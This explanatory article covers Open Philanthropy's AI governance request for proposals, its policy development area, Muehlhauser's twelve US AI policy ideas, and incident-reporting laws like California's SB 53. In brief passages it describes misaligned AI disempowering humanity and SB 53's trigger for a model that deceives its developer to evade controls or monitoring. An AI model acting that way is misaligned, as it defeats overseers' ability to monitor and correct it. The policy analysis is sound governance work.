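# Open Philanthropy's AI governance request for proposals: funding for policy development

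## What the request was and what "policy development" meant in it

Between July 2024 and January 2026, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, ran a request for proposals on AI governance, the field concerned with the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In a request for proposals, a funder describes the work it wants to pay for, and people apply to do it. The request covered six subject areas. One of them, policy development, was for government policies worked out in enough detail for officials to debate and implement.

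### The funder and the launch

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff research and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes, and by late 2025 the organisation had helped them give more than $4 billion.

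Open Philanthropy stayed separate from Good Ventures because it hoped to advise other donors as well. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that other donors accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. On 18 November 2025, while the request was open, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and it gave the expansion of its work with other donors as a key reason (Coefficient Giving, 2025, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*).

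Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, the web page that set out the call, named Good Ventures and "more than 20" other philanthropists as possible sources of money. Open Philanthropy expected these other donors to give over $50 million to the field in 2024, though it admitted that they did not act on most of its recommendations. It told applicants that their chances rose substantially if they let it share their materials. The results are harder to trace because the public grants database, as Berger noted, generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures.

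Julian Hazell announced the request on Open Philanthropy's behalf on 17 July 2024, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024). It had no deadline and had already been open for more than half a year when, in spring 2025, the web page of the funder's AI programme, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed it beside two new requests. Those were for work on technical AI safety and on tests of what AI systems can do, and both had deadlines in April 2025. Berger also dated the launch of the governance request to 2024 and described it as the first request for proposals from the funder's AI governance and policy team.

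### Risks on the scale of transformative AI

Open Philanthropy began from the view that AI could bring enormous benefits under good governance but could also cause catastrophic harm soon, "e.g. in the next 15 years". Its two leading examples were people who deliberately misuse advanced systems and a loss of human control over systems that act autonomously. A footnote went further and listed the extreme outcomes it had in mind:

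- misaligned AI systems, meaning ones whose goals conflict with what people want, permanently disempower humanity or drive it to extinction;
- AI systems help someone develop extremely powerful biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or develop them on their own;
- technology speeds up so sharply that it disrupts global institutions and the balance of power between states, perhaps irreversibly.

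The last of these can arise without a malicious user or an out-of-control system, so the range of eligible work is wider than the two leading examples suggest. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there was still scientific debate about the nature and extent of all these risks.

The request excluded work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks from AI, and the standard was impact on the scale of "transformative AI". Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined that term roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

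Because this left so much room for judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which a system could meet in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, as a sufficiently advanced surveillance system or autonomous weapon might be. The definition does not require a system to have a humanlike mind or to match people at everything.

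Readers kept underestimating how large a change the funder meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

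Whether a policy idea passed the test therefore depended more on how large the effects in question were than on its topic. A rule about how hospitals buy diagnostic software would ordinarily fail, while a licensing scheme for the most capable models might pass. A liability rule could pass or fail, depending on whether it was meant to compensate people for everyday errors or to deter a developer from releasing something that could help build a weapon.

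The test also assumed a forecast that many people reject, and Muehlhauser called Open Philanthropy's view of the odds "very contentious". Open Philanthropy did not ask applicants to agree with it. It said that familiarity with its outlook would probably help, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree significantly with most of its AI staff. A sceptic about transformative AI could apply, but would have had to write a proposal for a scenario they thought unlikely.

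### The definition, taken apart

Open Philanthropy defined policy development as "developing and vetting government policy proposals", and wanted the proposals to have "enough detail" for policymakers to debate and implement them.

Five of the six definitions open with "developing and vetting", so those verbs did little to distinguish policy development from the other areas. Open Philanthropy's description of the research it hoped to support shows more clearly what they covered. Developing a policy could mean working out the details of a popular high-level idea, finding another way to implement an existing proposal, or setting out what would have to be in place first and how to get there.

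Vetting could mean weighing the evidence behind a proposal, collecting forecasts or expert opinion on it, or studying how earlier societies handled dangerous or fast-moving technologies. Open Philanthropy included arguments that a policy would be "unfeasible or unwise" to implement, so an analysis that opposed a policy was as eligible as one that drafted it. The definition joins the two verbs with "and", but the research examples treat them as alternatives, which seems the better reading.

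The word "government" distinguished the area from rules that companies adopt voluntarily. The definition is not limited to a particular country or level of government, so a bill for a national parliament, a regulation for a single ministry or a statute for an American state would all have fitted. People from any country could apply, although grants to organisations that US law does not recognise as charities needed extra checks.

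National policy had no subject area of its own, so proposals for national legislation or regulation belonged under policy development by default. Such work was welcome: national policy comes first in Berger's list of what the AI governance team supported in 2024. The wording also allowed state and local proposals, so policy development was not limited to national policy. Open Philanthropy did not say where EU proposals should go. The EU makes binding law, as a government does, but it is also a body of many states, and multilateral governance had its own subject area.

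"Enough detail" meant enough to debate a policy and enough to implement it, and the second standard is harder to meet. To debate a policy, people need to know who would have to do what, and at what cost. To implement it, an official also needs to know which body acts, under what legal power, and from when. A paper that only called for "independent oversight" of the most capable AI models would meet neither standard. Open Philanthropy did not specify how much detail was enough, for example by requiring draft legislative text, so applicants had to judge it by the intended reader. In its advice on research projects, it said that a realistic scope would often involve a specific audience for the final output.

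Along with the definition, Open Philanthropy linked to example policies that it said "seem like they might be valuable" but typically needed more development and debate. This was well short of an endorsement. On this account, the field already had ideas for AI policy but had not developed them enough for a government to adopt or sensibly refuse them.

Applicants could propose more than research papers. They chose a subject area and, separately, a type of proposal. The types were research projects, training or mentorship programmes, general support (unrestricted money for an existing organisation) and other projects. One of Open Philanthropy's examples of other projects was a website that tracks policy proposals and legislation. The training category included helping people already working in government understand the possible effects of advanced AI and the options for reducing the risks.

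### The other five areas, and where a question about audits belongs

The boundaries between the six areas are easiest to see by considering a single policy. Suppose a government is considering mandatory third-party audits, which would require AI developers to let an outside body examine their models or safety practices and report on them. The middle column below condenses Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the areas, and the questions on the right are illustrations.

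| Subject area | Work it covered | A question about mandatory audits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy development | Government policies in enough detail to debate and implement | Which developers must undergo an audit, which agency supervises it, and what follows a bad result? |
| Technical AI governance | Technical mechanisms that make governance more effective or more feasible, and technical questions that bear on decisions | Which tests can an auditor run, and how can it learn enough without exposing the developer's secrets? |
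| Frontier company policy | Practices that companies building the most capable models could adopt, by choice or under compulsion | At what points in building a model should a company call in auditors, and who inside it should see the findings? |
| International AI governance | Routes to broad multilateral governance, and cooperation among key states | Should one country accept an audit carried out in another? |
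| Law | Legal frameworks and tools, issues such as liability and antitrust, and sound legal drafting | Does an existing statute already allow a regulator to require audits, and who is liable if an auditor misses a danger? |
| Strategic analysis and threat modeling | How transformative AI might arrive, how fast, and what could go wrong | Which catastrophes would an audit catch, and would there be time to act on it? |

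Some of these areas overlap. Open Philanthropy listed third-party audits under frontier company policy, which covered measures that companies "could volunteer or be required to implement". An audit required by law fits that description, but it is also a government policy. One workable division is to put the design of the audit under company policy and the design of the legal obligation under policy development. Drafting an audit bill would also overlap with law, where the funder wanted to encourage "sound legal drafting of impactful AI policies".

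Open Philanthropy told applicants that one project could cover several of the six areas, so choosing the right one mattered little. A think tank could propose in a single application to draft a bill, check its legal basis and work out what auditors would be able to test. Open Philanthropy would also consider exceptional proposals from outside the six areas if they bore on catastrophic risks from AI, though it expected to be less excited about them. Because the areas overlap, anyone who tries to count how much of the resulting work was policy development has to make judgement calls. A grant for audit legislation, for example, could reasonably go in three of the six areas.

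### How the wording changed

The definition of policy development stayed the same throughout, though the material around it changed. The same sentence appears in Hazell's July 2024 announcement, on the funder's page in August 2025, and on that page again in July 2026, six months after the call had closed.

At launch and in August 2025, the definition ended with three links to documents containing example policies. By July 2026, the definition in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* had two. The funder had also replaced its old name with the new one, added a notice at the top that the call had closed on 25 January 2026, and removed an invitation to send anonymous feedback.

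The other substantive change is a passage added below the assessment criteria, in which Coefficient Giving describes itself as nonpartisan, calls AI governance a bipartisan issue and welcomes proposals "from across the political spectrum". The August 2025 version lacks this passage but did not restrict applicants by their politics, so the addition did not change who was eligible. The page gives no reason or date for adding the passage or dropping the link. People who applied in the first year did not see the statement about politics, but without a date it is unclear whether later applicants saw it before the call closed.

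## Which policies were wanted, and what makes one ready to implement

The request's entry on policy development named no policies. Open Philanthropy only linked to examples that it thought needed more work. The links were labeled just "here", and the linked documents remain unidentified.

Elsewhere in the request, Open Philanthropy listed some existing papers as examples of research it could fund, including *Secure, Governable Chips*, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* and *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*. Chip hardware, liability and rules for the most capable models were therefore all plausible subjects. A list by Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, is better evidence of which policies it wanted.

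### Twelve tentative ideas

*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published fifteen months before the request opened, set out measures that Muehlhauser guessed would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. He thought the US generally over-regulates, but he made an exception for AI, which half the experts responding to a survey thought had a reasonable chance of leading to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

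He stressed that these were his own opinions, not those of Open Philanthropy or of Anthropic, the AI company on whose board he sat. The ideas were not original to him and had not received enough scrutiny, and any of them might do more harm than good. To his knowledge, none was detailed enough to implement immediately.

That remark about detail is close to what the request said about its own linked examples, so the list is useful evidence. It records what the head of the programme considered promising and unfinished, but it does not establish what the funder preferred in 2024 or whether Muehlhauser still held those views then. It is also unknown whether his list was one of the linked documents.

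**Chips and exports.** Muehlhauser proposed export controls on frontier models, perhaps on any model trained with as much computing power as $1 billion could buy in 2023. He also proposed restricting some access to models over the internet, because people can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one that performs about as well. For hardware, he proposed mandatory security features on advanced chips, a system for tracking them, and a licence to bring large numbers of them together.

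The US has twice used export controls on AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Trump administration dropped it that May. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

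Chip tracking has come close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips that American companies export. A House committee approved it 42–0, Legis1 reported. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee lawmakers wanted in the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed the package. The Act is also narrower than Muehlhauser's idea, since it concerns exported chips and would not license large clusters.

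**Licensing and testing.** He wanted developers to need a licence for frontier models and to put those models through stringent safety tests, some run by an independent auditor. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model, but does not need a licence to train it. The US government relies on a framework for access to models before release. It calls the framework voluntary, though Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

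**Security.** Muehlhauser proposed requiring extra protection for computer systems, buildings and staff to guard against the theft of frontier models, starting during training. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is lighter because it lets large developers set their own standard. They must publish how they secure unreleased model weights, and can face penalties if they do not follow their published framework.

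**Incident reporting, liability and antitrust.** Of these ideas, incident reporting has most clearly become law, and a later part of this section covers it in detail. Muehlhauser also wanted clearer liability rules for concrete harms, including those caused by negligent security. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but a broader directive on defective products now covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. In the US, liability for AI harms still depends mostly on each state's general law. Muehlhauser also proposed a narrow antitrust exemption to let rival developers cooperate on safety and security, but it does not appear to have become law.

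**Research funding.** Two of the ideas needed money more than new legal duties. The first was to fund research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and testing. Muehlhauser warned that a loosely specified programme could speed up AI capabilities more than safety. The second was to fund defensive information security, where he thought even the broadest funding would help. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended investing in interpretability and control, but the recommendation commits no money until Congress or an agency budgets for it.

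**Emergency shutdown.** The last idea was a way to quickly stop large computing clusters and training runs, such as a power cutoff that does not depend on a network. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most data centres had no such mechanism. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but the governor vetoed it. The AI Act lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which does not itself stop a training run.

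Companies might adopt a shutdown procedure without a law requiring it if somebody designed a good one that cost little to run. Lizka (2023) reposted the list for discussion in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, and a reader called MathiasKB suggested that the lack of a workable procedure was as much of an obstacle as persuading companies to adopt one.

Muehlhauser deliberately left out some popular options. He had not seen a proposal for a new global institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective, and guessed that the US would do better to act first and then persuade other countries. He gave low priority to laws whose only benefit was to slow AI down, because he cared more about being able to slow it during the most dangerous period. He also guessed that a national research cloud, meaning publicly provided computing power for researchers, would be unhelpful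 because it would let more people carry out dangerous training runs.

### From an idea to a rule that an official can apply

MathiasKB also asked for a separate, much more detailed post on each recommendation. The funder still describes the need in similar terms. Caleb Watney, who took over its US AI policy work from Muehlhauser, said philanthropy should make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" (Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026)).

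The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy think tank, has published a guide to that vetting, *Increasing the “Policy Readiness” of Ideas*. NASA and the US Defense Department rate technologies by "readiness level", from basic research to readiness for use. The guide applies the same idea to policy through twelve questions that a time-pressed official is likely to ask.

Several of the questions are about whether there is a case for acting: what the problem is, what its root cause is, why government should deal with it, and what happened when earlier officials or other countries tried. Others are about the options: who would have to approve and implement each one, what evidence supports it, what it would cost, whether it is politically and administratively feasible, and what unintended consequences it might have. FAS also asks how officials would measure progress and what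 they would do if people gamed the measure, as a police chief might by reclassifying violent crimes.

A policy also needs paperwork, because a minister or agency head cannot act on a think-tank report alone. Depending on the route, this may include a memo that sets out the options, a draft bill or executive order, a formal notice of a proposed regulation, a budget request, or even job descriptions for the people who will do the work. FAS also asks whether critics have reviewed the idea, whether a coalition supports it, and whether the agency in charge has the capacity to carry it out.

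These questions would improve almost any proposal, but they are mostly about whether to adopt a policy. An author who wants to impose a legal duty also has to decide who is covered, what event triggers the duty, how long people have to comply, who enforces it, and what happens to those who don't comply. FAS does not ask about triggers, deadlines or penalties, though specifying them often shows that a vague idea is several different policies.

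Chip tracking shows the difference between a policy someone wants and one that is ready to implement. Muehlhauser wrote that chips "over a certain capability threshold" should be tracked. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) instead listed products by export classification number, beginning with 3A090 and 3A001.z, which an exporter can look up. The draft also set out acceptable ways to establish a chip's location, including a signal exchanged with a trusted server at a known place and certification that an American company keeps continuous and secure control of the chip. Export would trigger the requirements, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to put the main ones in place, according to Legis1.

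The rule was precisely worded, but it was still unclear whether it would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes the chipmaker Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters who asked it to confirm his account. An independent test of the mechanism would be more useful to a legislator than either statement, and a policy development grant could pay for that kind of vetting.

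### Incident reporting, worked through

Muehlhauser suggested requiring "certain kinds of AI incident reporting", modeled on aviation or data-breach laws. The aim was to track both harms and close calls so that safety measures could adapt quickly, and he added that a regulator could keep many of the reports confidential. Legislators could debate this idea, but it is not specific enough for an official to implement.

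The table compares the drafting of the idea with that of two laws. It does not imply that the request influenced either law, and the EU had adopted its act before the request opened.

| What an official needs to know | The 2023 idea | California's SB 53 | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | AI developers, by implication | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
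| What triggers a report? | "Certain kinds" of incident | Any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment |
| To whom? | A regulatory body | California's Office of Emergency Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| By when? | Open | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
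| What is the maximum penalty? | Open | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Defining the trigger took the most work. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and it defines such a risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also covers the theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control over a model, if death or bodily injury results. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

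Both laws are narrower than the one-line idea, which aimed to track close calls. That is a real loss for anyone who thinks near misses are the best warning of a catastrophe. Three of the four California provisions, all except the one on deception, apply only once some harm has occurred. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft under the provision on weights. The EU's definition also depends on harm that has already happened, although that includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

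California's deadlines are fixed, while the EU's "without undue delay" is open to interpretation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. Initial reports are due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. The code lists the theft of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so it covers the case that California's provision leaves out.

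SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but its civil penalty applies only to large ones, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A small company that trained a very large model would have to report, but would not face that fine if it didn't. For the largest developers, $1 million is a modest sum, whereas the EU's limit on fines rises with turnover. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

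SB 53 directly addresses one part of the 2023 idea by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. It is less clear whether the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, can make good use of them. The office coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, and would need AI specialists to interpret a report about a deceptive model. This is the FAS question about agency capacity, which careful drafting of the bill cannot resolve.

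### Cowen's objections, and how far the replies go

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the twelve ideas within days, in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety*. He accepted some of them, provided that regulators applied them liberally, noting that new iPhones need regulatory consent without much harm to progress. He withheld judgement on chip tracking, licensing, security rules and testing because he could not tell how strict the standard would be or who would decide. His complaint was that these ideas were not ready, and a draft that defined the covered chips and named the responsible department would at least give him something to accept or reject.

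He used his strongest language against the security features on chips, which he took to mean "a complete surveillance society" for computers. He expected such rules to push activity underground and damage the reputation of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to the funder. He asked whether he could still bring a computer in from Mexico. He also objected that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list, and opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harms.

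The fullest reply to the surveillance charge came three years later in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which was not addressed to Cowen. Alexander defended Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the US and China to regulate AI jointly by accounting for all AI chips. These chips cost around $40,000 each and sit in data centres, so inspectors would visit factories and large companies, not homes. He compared this to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, under which manufacturers and pharmacies register and submit to inspection.

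The comparison is useful partly because it includes the drawbacks of regulation. Alexander conceded that the medicine rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. He guessed that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to near the top in how annoying its regulations are, and would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. He also noted that in January 2026 the Trump administration had already required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and certify physical security, as part of a plan to allow some chip sales to China, and that almost nobody had complained of tyranny.

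The draft Chip Security Act gives Cowen little reason to worry about the computer from Mexico. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill explicitly excludes consumer hardware and avoids language that suggests mandatory kill switches.

Muehlhauser had more extensive features in mind, which could monitor what a chip was doing, limit its use or shut it down remotely. He assumed that monitoring was possible "without leaking sensitive IP", and the surveillance objection depends largely on whether that is true. The intrusion is small if a chip can prove that it is not part of a forbidden training run while revealing nothing else. Otherwise, an inspector would need to see a great deal of lawful work to find the unlawful part. Alexander's argument about who gets inspected does not settle this. The draft bill postpones the question by leaving more invasive measures, such as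 telemetry and performance limits, until after a feasibility study.

Cowen also objected that it was inconsistent to treat AI as so dangerous and propose all these regulations, yet leave the government's support for AI research alone. Muehlhauser had partly answered this in a footnote. He had once weakly favoured chip subsidies and public funding for AI research, but had come to weakly expect them to do net harm because they might bring transformative AI sooner. He thought skilled immigration might be an exception, since it moves talent between countries rather than creating it. But he did not propose ending any existing subsidy, so Cowen's criticism still holds on that point.

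## How applicants were chosen, and the complaint that drafting was underfunded

Suppose that in October 2025 a think tank wanted to amend California's SB 53 to make developers report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt. It had found a flaw in the statute and had a fairly clear reader in mind, but it had no money, and Open Philanthropy's request for proposals was an obvious place to apply for some.

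### From a one-hour form to a grant

The think tank would have begun with a short expression-of-interest form. Open Philanthropy suggested spending no more than an hour on it, assuming the applicant already had a plan. It aimed to reply to everyone within three weeks and to most within one, but did not intend to give feedback on most forms.

Applicants who passed the first stage typically filled in a full proposal, which Open Philanthropy expected to take two to six hours. It aimed to decide within another three weeks whether to open a grant investigation. Even on schedule, an applicant could spend seven hours writing and wait six weeks before meeting the person who would investigate the grant.

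According to an older Open Philanthropy guide, such an investigator usually talked to the applicant and other people, asked for documents, and wrote up a view for colleagues to discuss. Larger grants received closer scrutiny. The think tank could still revise its plan during these conversations, and would settle the final budget then. A rough first budget was therefore not a serious problem, but an applicant who could not explain who would use the amendment might never have reached this stage.

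Open Philanthropy advised organisations that had received an earlier grant to first contact the investigator who handled their most recent one. The investigator might still ask them to fill in the form.

### Which type of proposal to choose

Applicants could pick several types of proposal in the expression of interest, but had to choose one main type for the full proposal. The SB 53 amendment would have fit most naturally as a research project, since that category included policy reports and legal analysis as well as academic work.

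General support suited a think tank that already drafted bills and wanted money for whichever bill mattered next. This flexibility is valuable in policy work because a chance to legislate can come and go within a session. But Open Philanthropy held applications for general support to a higher standard and expected an organisation's plans to stay close to its past successes.

A training grant could have paid for a course that taught legislative staff about model security, but it did not fit the draft well. The "other projects" category covered work such as events and online tools, and Open Philanthropy thought these applications were less likely to succeed by default.

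### The six criteria

Open Philanthropy published six criteria without numerical weights and judged applications "holistically". The right-hand column applies them to the imagined amendment.

| Criterion | What Open Philanthropy asked | What the amendment would need |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Could the work plausibly make a global catastrophe less likely or less severe, and do the planned activities fit that aim? | An account of how an early report of theft would help someone prevent harm, and of who might take up the draft |
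| Track record | Has the applicant run similar projects well, or shown promise? | Earlier policy work that officials used, or an adviser who has drafted statutes |
| Strategic judgment | Does the applicant decide well under uncertainty, reason openly and pay attention to the size of effects? | A reason to amend this law now instead of waiting for a federal one |
| Project risks | Has the applicant identified the most serious ways the project could fail or do harm? | An admission that reopening the law might let opponents weaken it |
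| Cost-effectiveness | Is the budget reasonable, including the time the project takes from other people? | A budget for lawyers and security experts that also considers the time of outside reviewers |
| Scale | Is the project a suitable size for this funder? | Probably several drafts, since one would be too small |

In the first stage, Open Philanthropy concentrated on theory of change, track record and strategic judgment. Applicants had a lot to convey in an hour's writing, which probably favoured those whose record a reader could quickly recognise. Open Philanthropy would still consider researchers without a track record if the project was promising and particularly well scoped, and it suggested that they name advisers who knew the subject.

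For a first grant, Open Philanthropy typically preferred $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and would then consider renewing the grant, possibly at a larger size. It set no maximum. It thought smaller projects should ideally go to other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), but it would still consider small projects those funders had rejected.

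This range suited drafting poorly, because a lawyer could probably write one amendment in a few months for much less than $200,000. The think tank would have done better to propose a programme of several drafts or to seek funding elsewhere first.

Little bearing on catastrophic risk made an application ineligible. Other weaknesses counted against applicants without ruling them out:

- **No established institution.** Open Philanthropy was open to independent researchers but generally preferred people at think tanks or academic labs, which could help to plan a project, carry it out and publicise it.
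- **A vague scope.** It wanted to know which questions a project would answer, how firm the answers were likely to be, and which nearby questions the project would leave alone.
- **A new organisation with broad aims.** It would consider a new body set up for one well-defined job, but discouraged founders who wanted to start with several lines of work.

### Too many applications, and then none

Money was one limit. Open Philanthropy estimated that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic risks from AI came to less than $200 million a year, against about $10 billion for climate change in 2022, though it was unsure how comparable the figures were. It also estimated that other donors gave over $50 million, which would be more than a quarter of the AI total. Open Philanthropy warned that some proposals it liked would go unfunded.

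Coefficient Giving has said that many promising policy organisations need a more varied set of funders to achieve their goals. It has also said that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. Such a group could therefore need another donor even if its proposal were strong.

On 16 October 2024, three months after the launch, Open Philanthropy announced that the number of applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the request open and continued to read every submission, but it raised the bar at both written stages and said it would now reject some applications it would previously have taken forward. A rejection after that date is therefore weak evidence that an idea was bad.

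The request closed altogether on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said it expected its AI governance giving to keep growing that year, but wanted more of its staff to look for critical gaps themselves and fewer to work on this request. This was closer to its earlier approach. In an older guide to its grantmaking, it had said that it expected to find most opportunities through its own searching and networking, and that it almost never funded unsolicited proposals.

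The change could help or hurt policy drafting. A funder that notices a missing bill can look for someone to write it, which may work better than waiting for the right applicant. But a capable drafter unknown to the staff can no longer apply through the one-hour form. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving still thought it would probably open more AI governance requests for proposals, but had not decided when.

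### The complaint about orphaned policies

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued that the field had plenty of policy ideas but too few people to turn them into law. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety legislation. He made the argument in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a sequence of seven online posts. The fifth post, "Orphaned Policies", deals with drafting.

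He had a direct interest in the outcome, since following his argument would have directed money to organisations like his. That does not make the argument wrong. His organisation, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), had asked Open Philanthropy and several other funders for money without success, and the first post was partly an appeal for donations. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year to keep its ten-person team and had about $150,000 left. It stopped most of its active work in June 2025 for lack of funding.

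Green-Lowe estimated in the sequence that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people largely by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in the US and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to one. He did not publish the list, for privacy reasons, but offered to share it with people who had a specific concern about the results.

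The ratio is plausible as a rough estimate, but it does not measure a shortage of drafters. Green-Lowe counted policy analysts as researchers, so the larger side of the ratio could include people who spent all year writing bills. He also treated drafting as a supporting activity. He ranked activities by their distance from government action, which changes companies' incentives directly: advocacy is one step away, drafting two, commentary on other people's proposals three, and general theory four. He wanted perhaps 10% or 20% of the field to draft, and most of the rest to advocate.

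To support his complaint about drafting, he listed eleven policies that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail. Several overlap with Muehlhauser's list. For example, he wrote that nobody had drafted a waiver letter for the Justice Department's antitrust chief to sign that would let rival developers discuss safety standards without fear of prosecution. He also wrote that advocates wanted developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance but had not settled what the minimum should be or what the coverage could exclude.

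The catalogue is an uneven guide to missing government policy. A clause by which companies would promise to share enormous profits belongs in a corporate charter rather than in legislation. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, already addressed the monitoring of computing power, though Green-Lowe thought important details were still missing.

He is more persuasive on what people learn by drafting. CAIP had written its own model bill, first published in April 2024, which would require private audits of frontier models and let a new government office block a release if an audit was inadequate. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the office. CAIP found that NIST, the federal standards agency, was not a regulator and did not want the enforcement work, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. Someone reviewing the literature would probably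 have missed this, because agencies' preferences seldom appear in academic papers.

### How far the replies go

One reader of "Orphaned Policies" replied that a field should propose far more policies than it drafts. The reader argued that it makes sense to discard ideas at every stage, because a few policies probably account for most of the benefit and some that look good at first turn out to be impractical or harmful. The reader quickly went through the catalogue's eleven ideas and judged only four robustly good, one of which did not seem urgent.

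Green-Lowe accepted much of this. He did not mind if the field proposed five or ten times as many ideas as it wrote up, but he objected to it spending five or ten times as much time on proposing ideas as on drafting, since having an idea should take much less time. He also knew of no organisation that compared the ideas, chose a few, wrote the legislation and took it to policymakers.

The remaining disagreement is about how to filter ideas. If an expert can spot a bad policy from a two-page summary, drafting the full bill is wasteful. But the trouble with NIST only became clear once CAIP had to name a department. A sensible compromise would be to draft the clauses most likely to fail, such as those that name the responsible agency or define what triggers a legal duty, before paying for a whole bill.

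In its rejection of CAIP, which Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy said that it held CAIP's thinking on policy development in high regard and that CAIP had shown it could develop and refine detailed ideas. It had doubts about CAIP's political skill and lobbying record. This weakens the claim that Open Philanthropy rejected CAIP because it undervalued drafting, although its praise for the drafting did not lead to funding. A former CAIP employee later blamed the organisation's own mistakes more than they had at first, notably hiring too quickly and putting people in unsuitable roles.

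Green-Lowe also objected to how Open Philanthropy made such decisions. He had spent five years helping American counties award homelessness grants using published scoring sheets, which might give up to eight points for delivering the promised number of apartments. Open Philanthropy's six criteria carried no points, and he could not tell how CAIP had done on each. It is unclear whether CAIP applied through the request, but he used the request's criteria as his standard.

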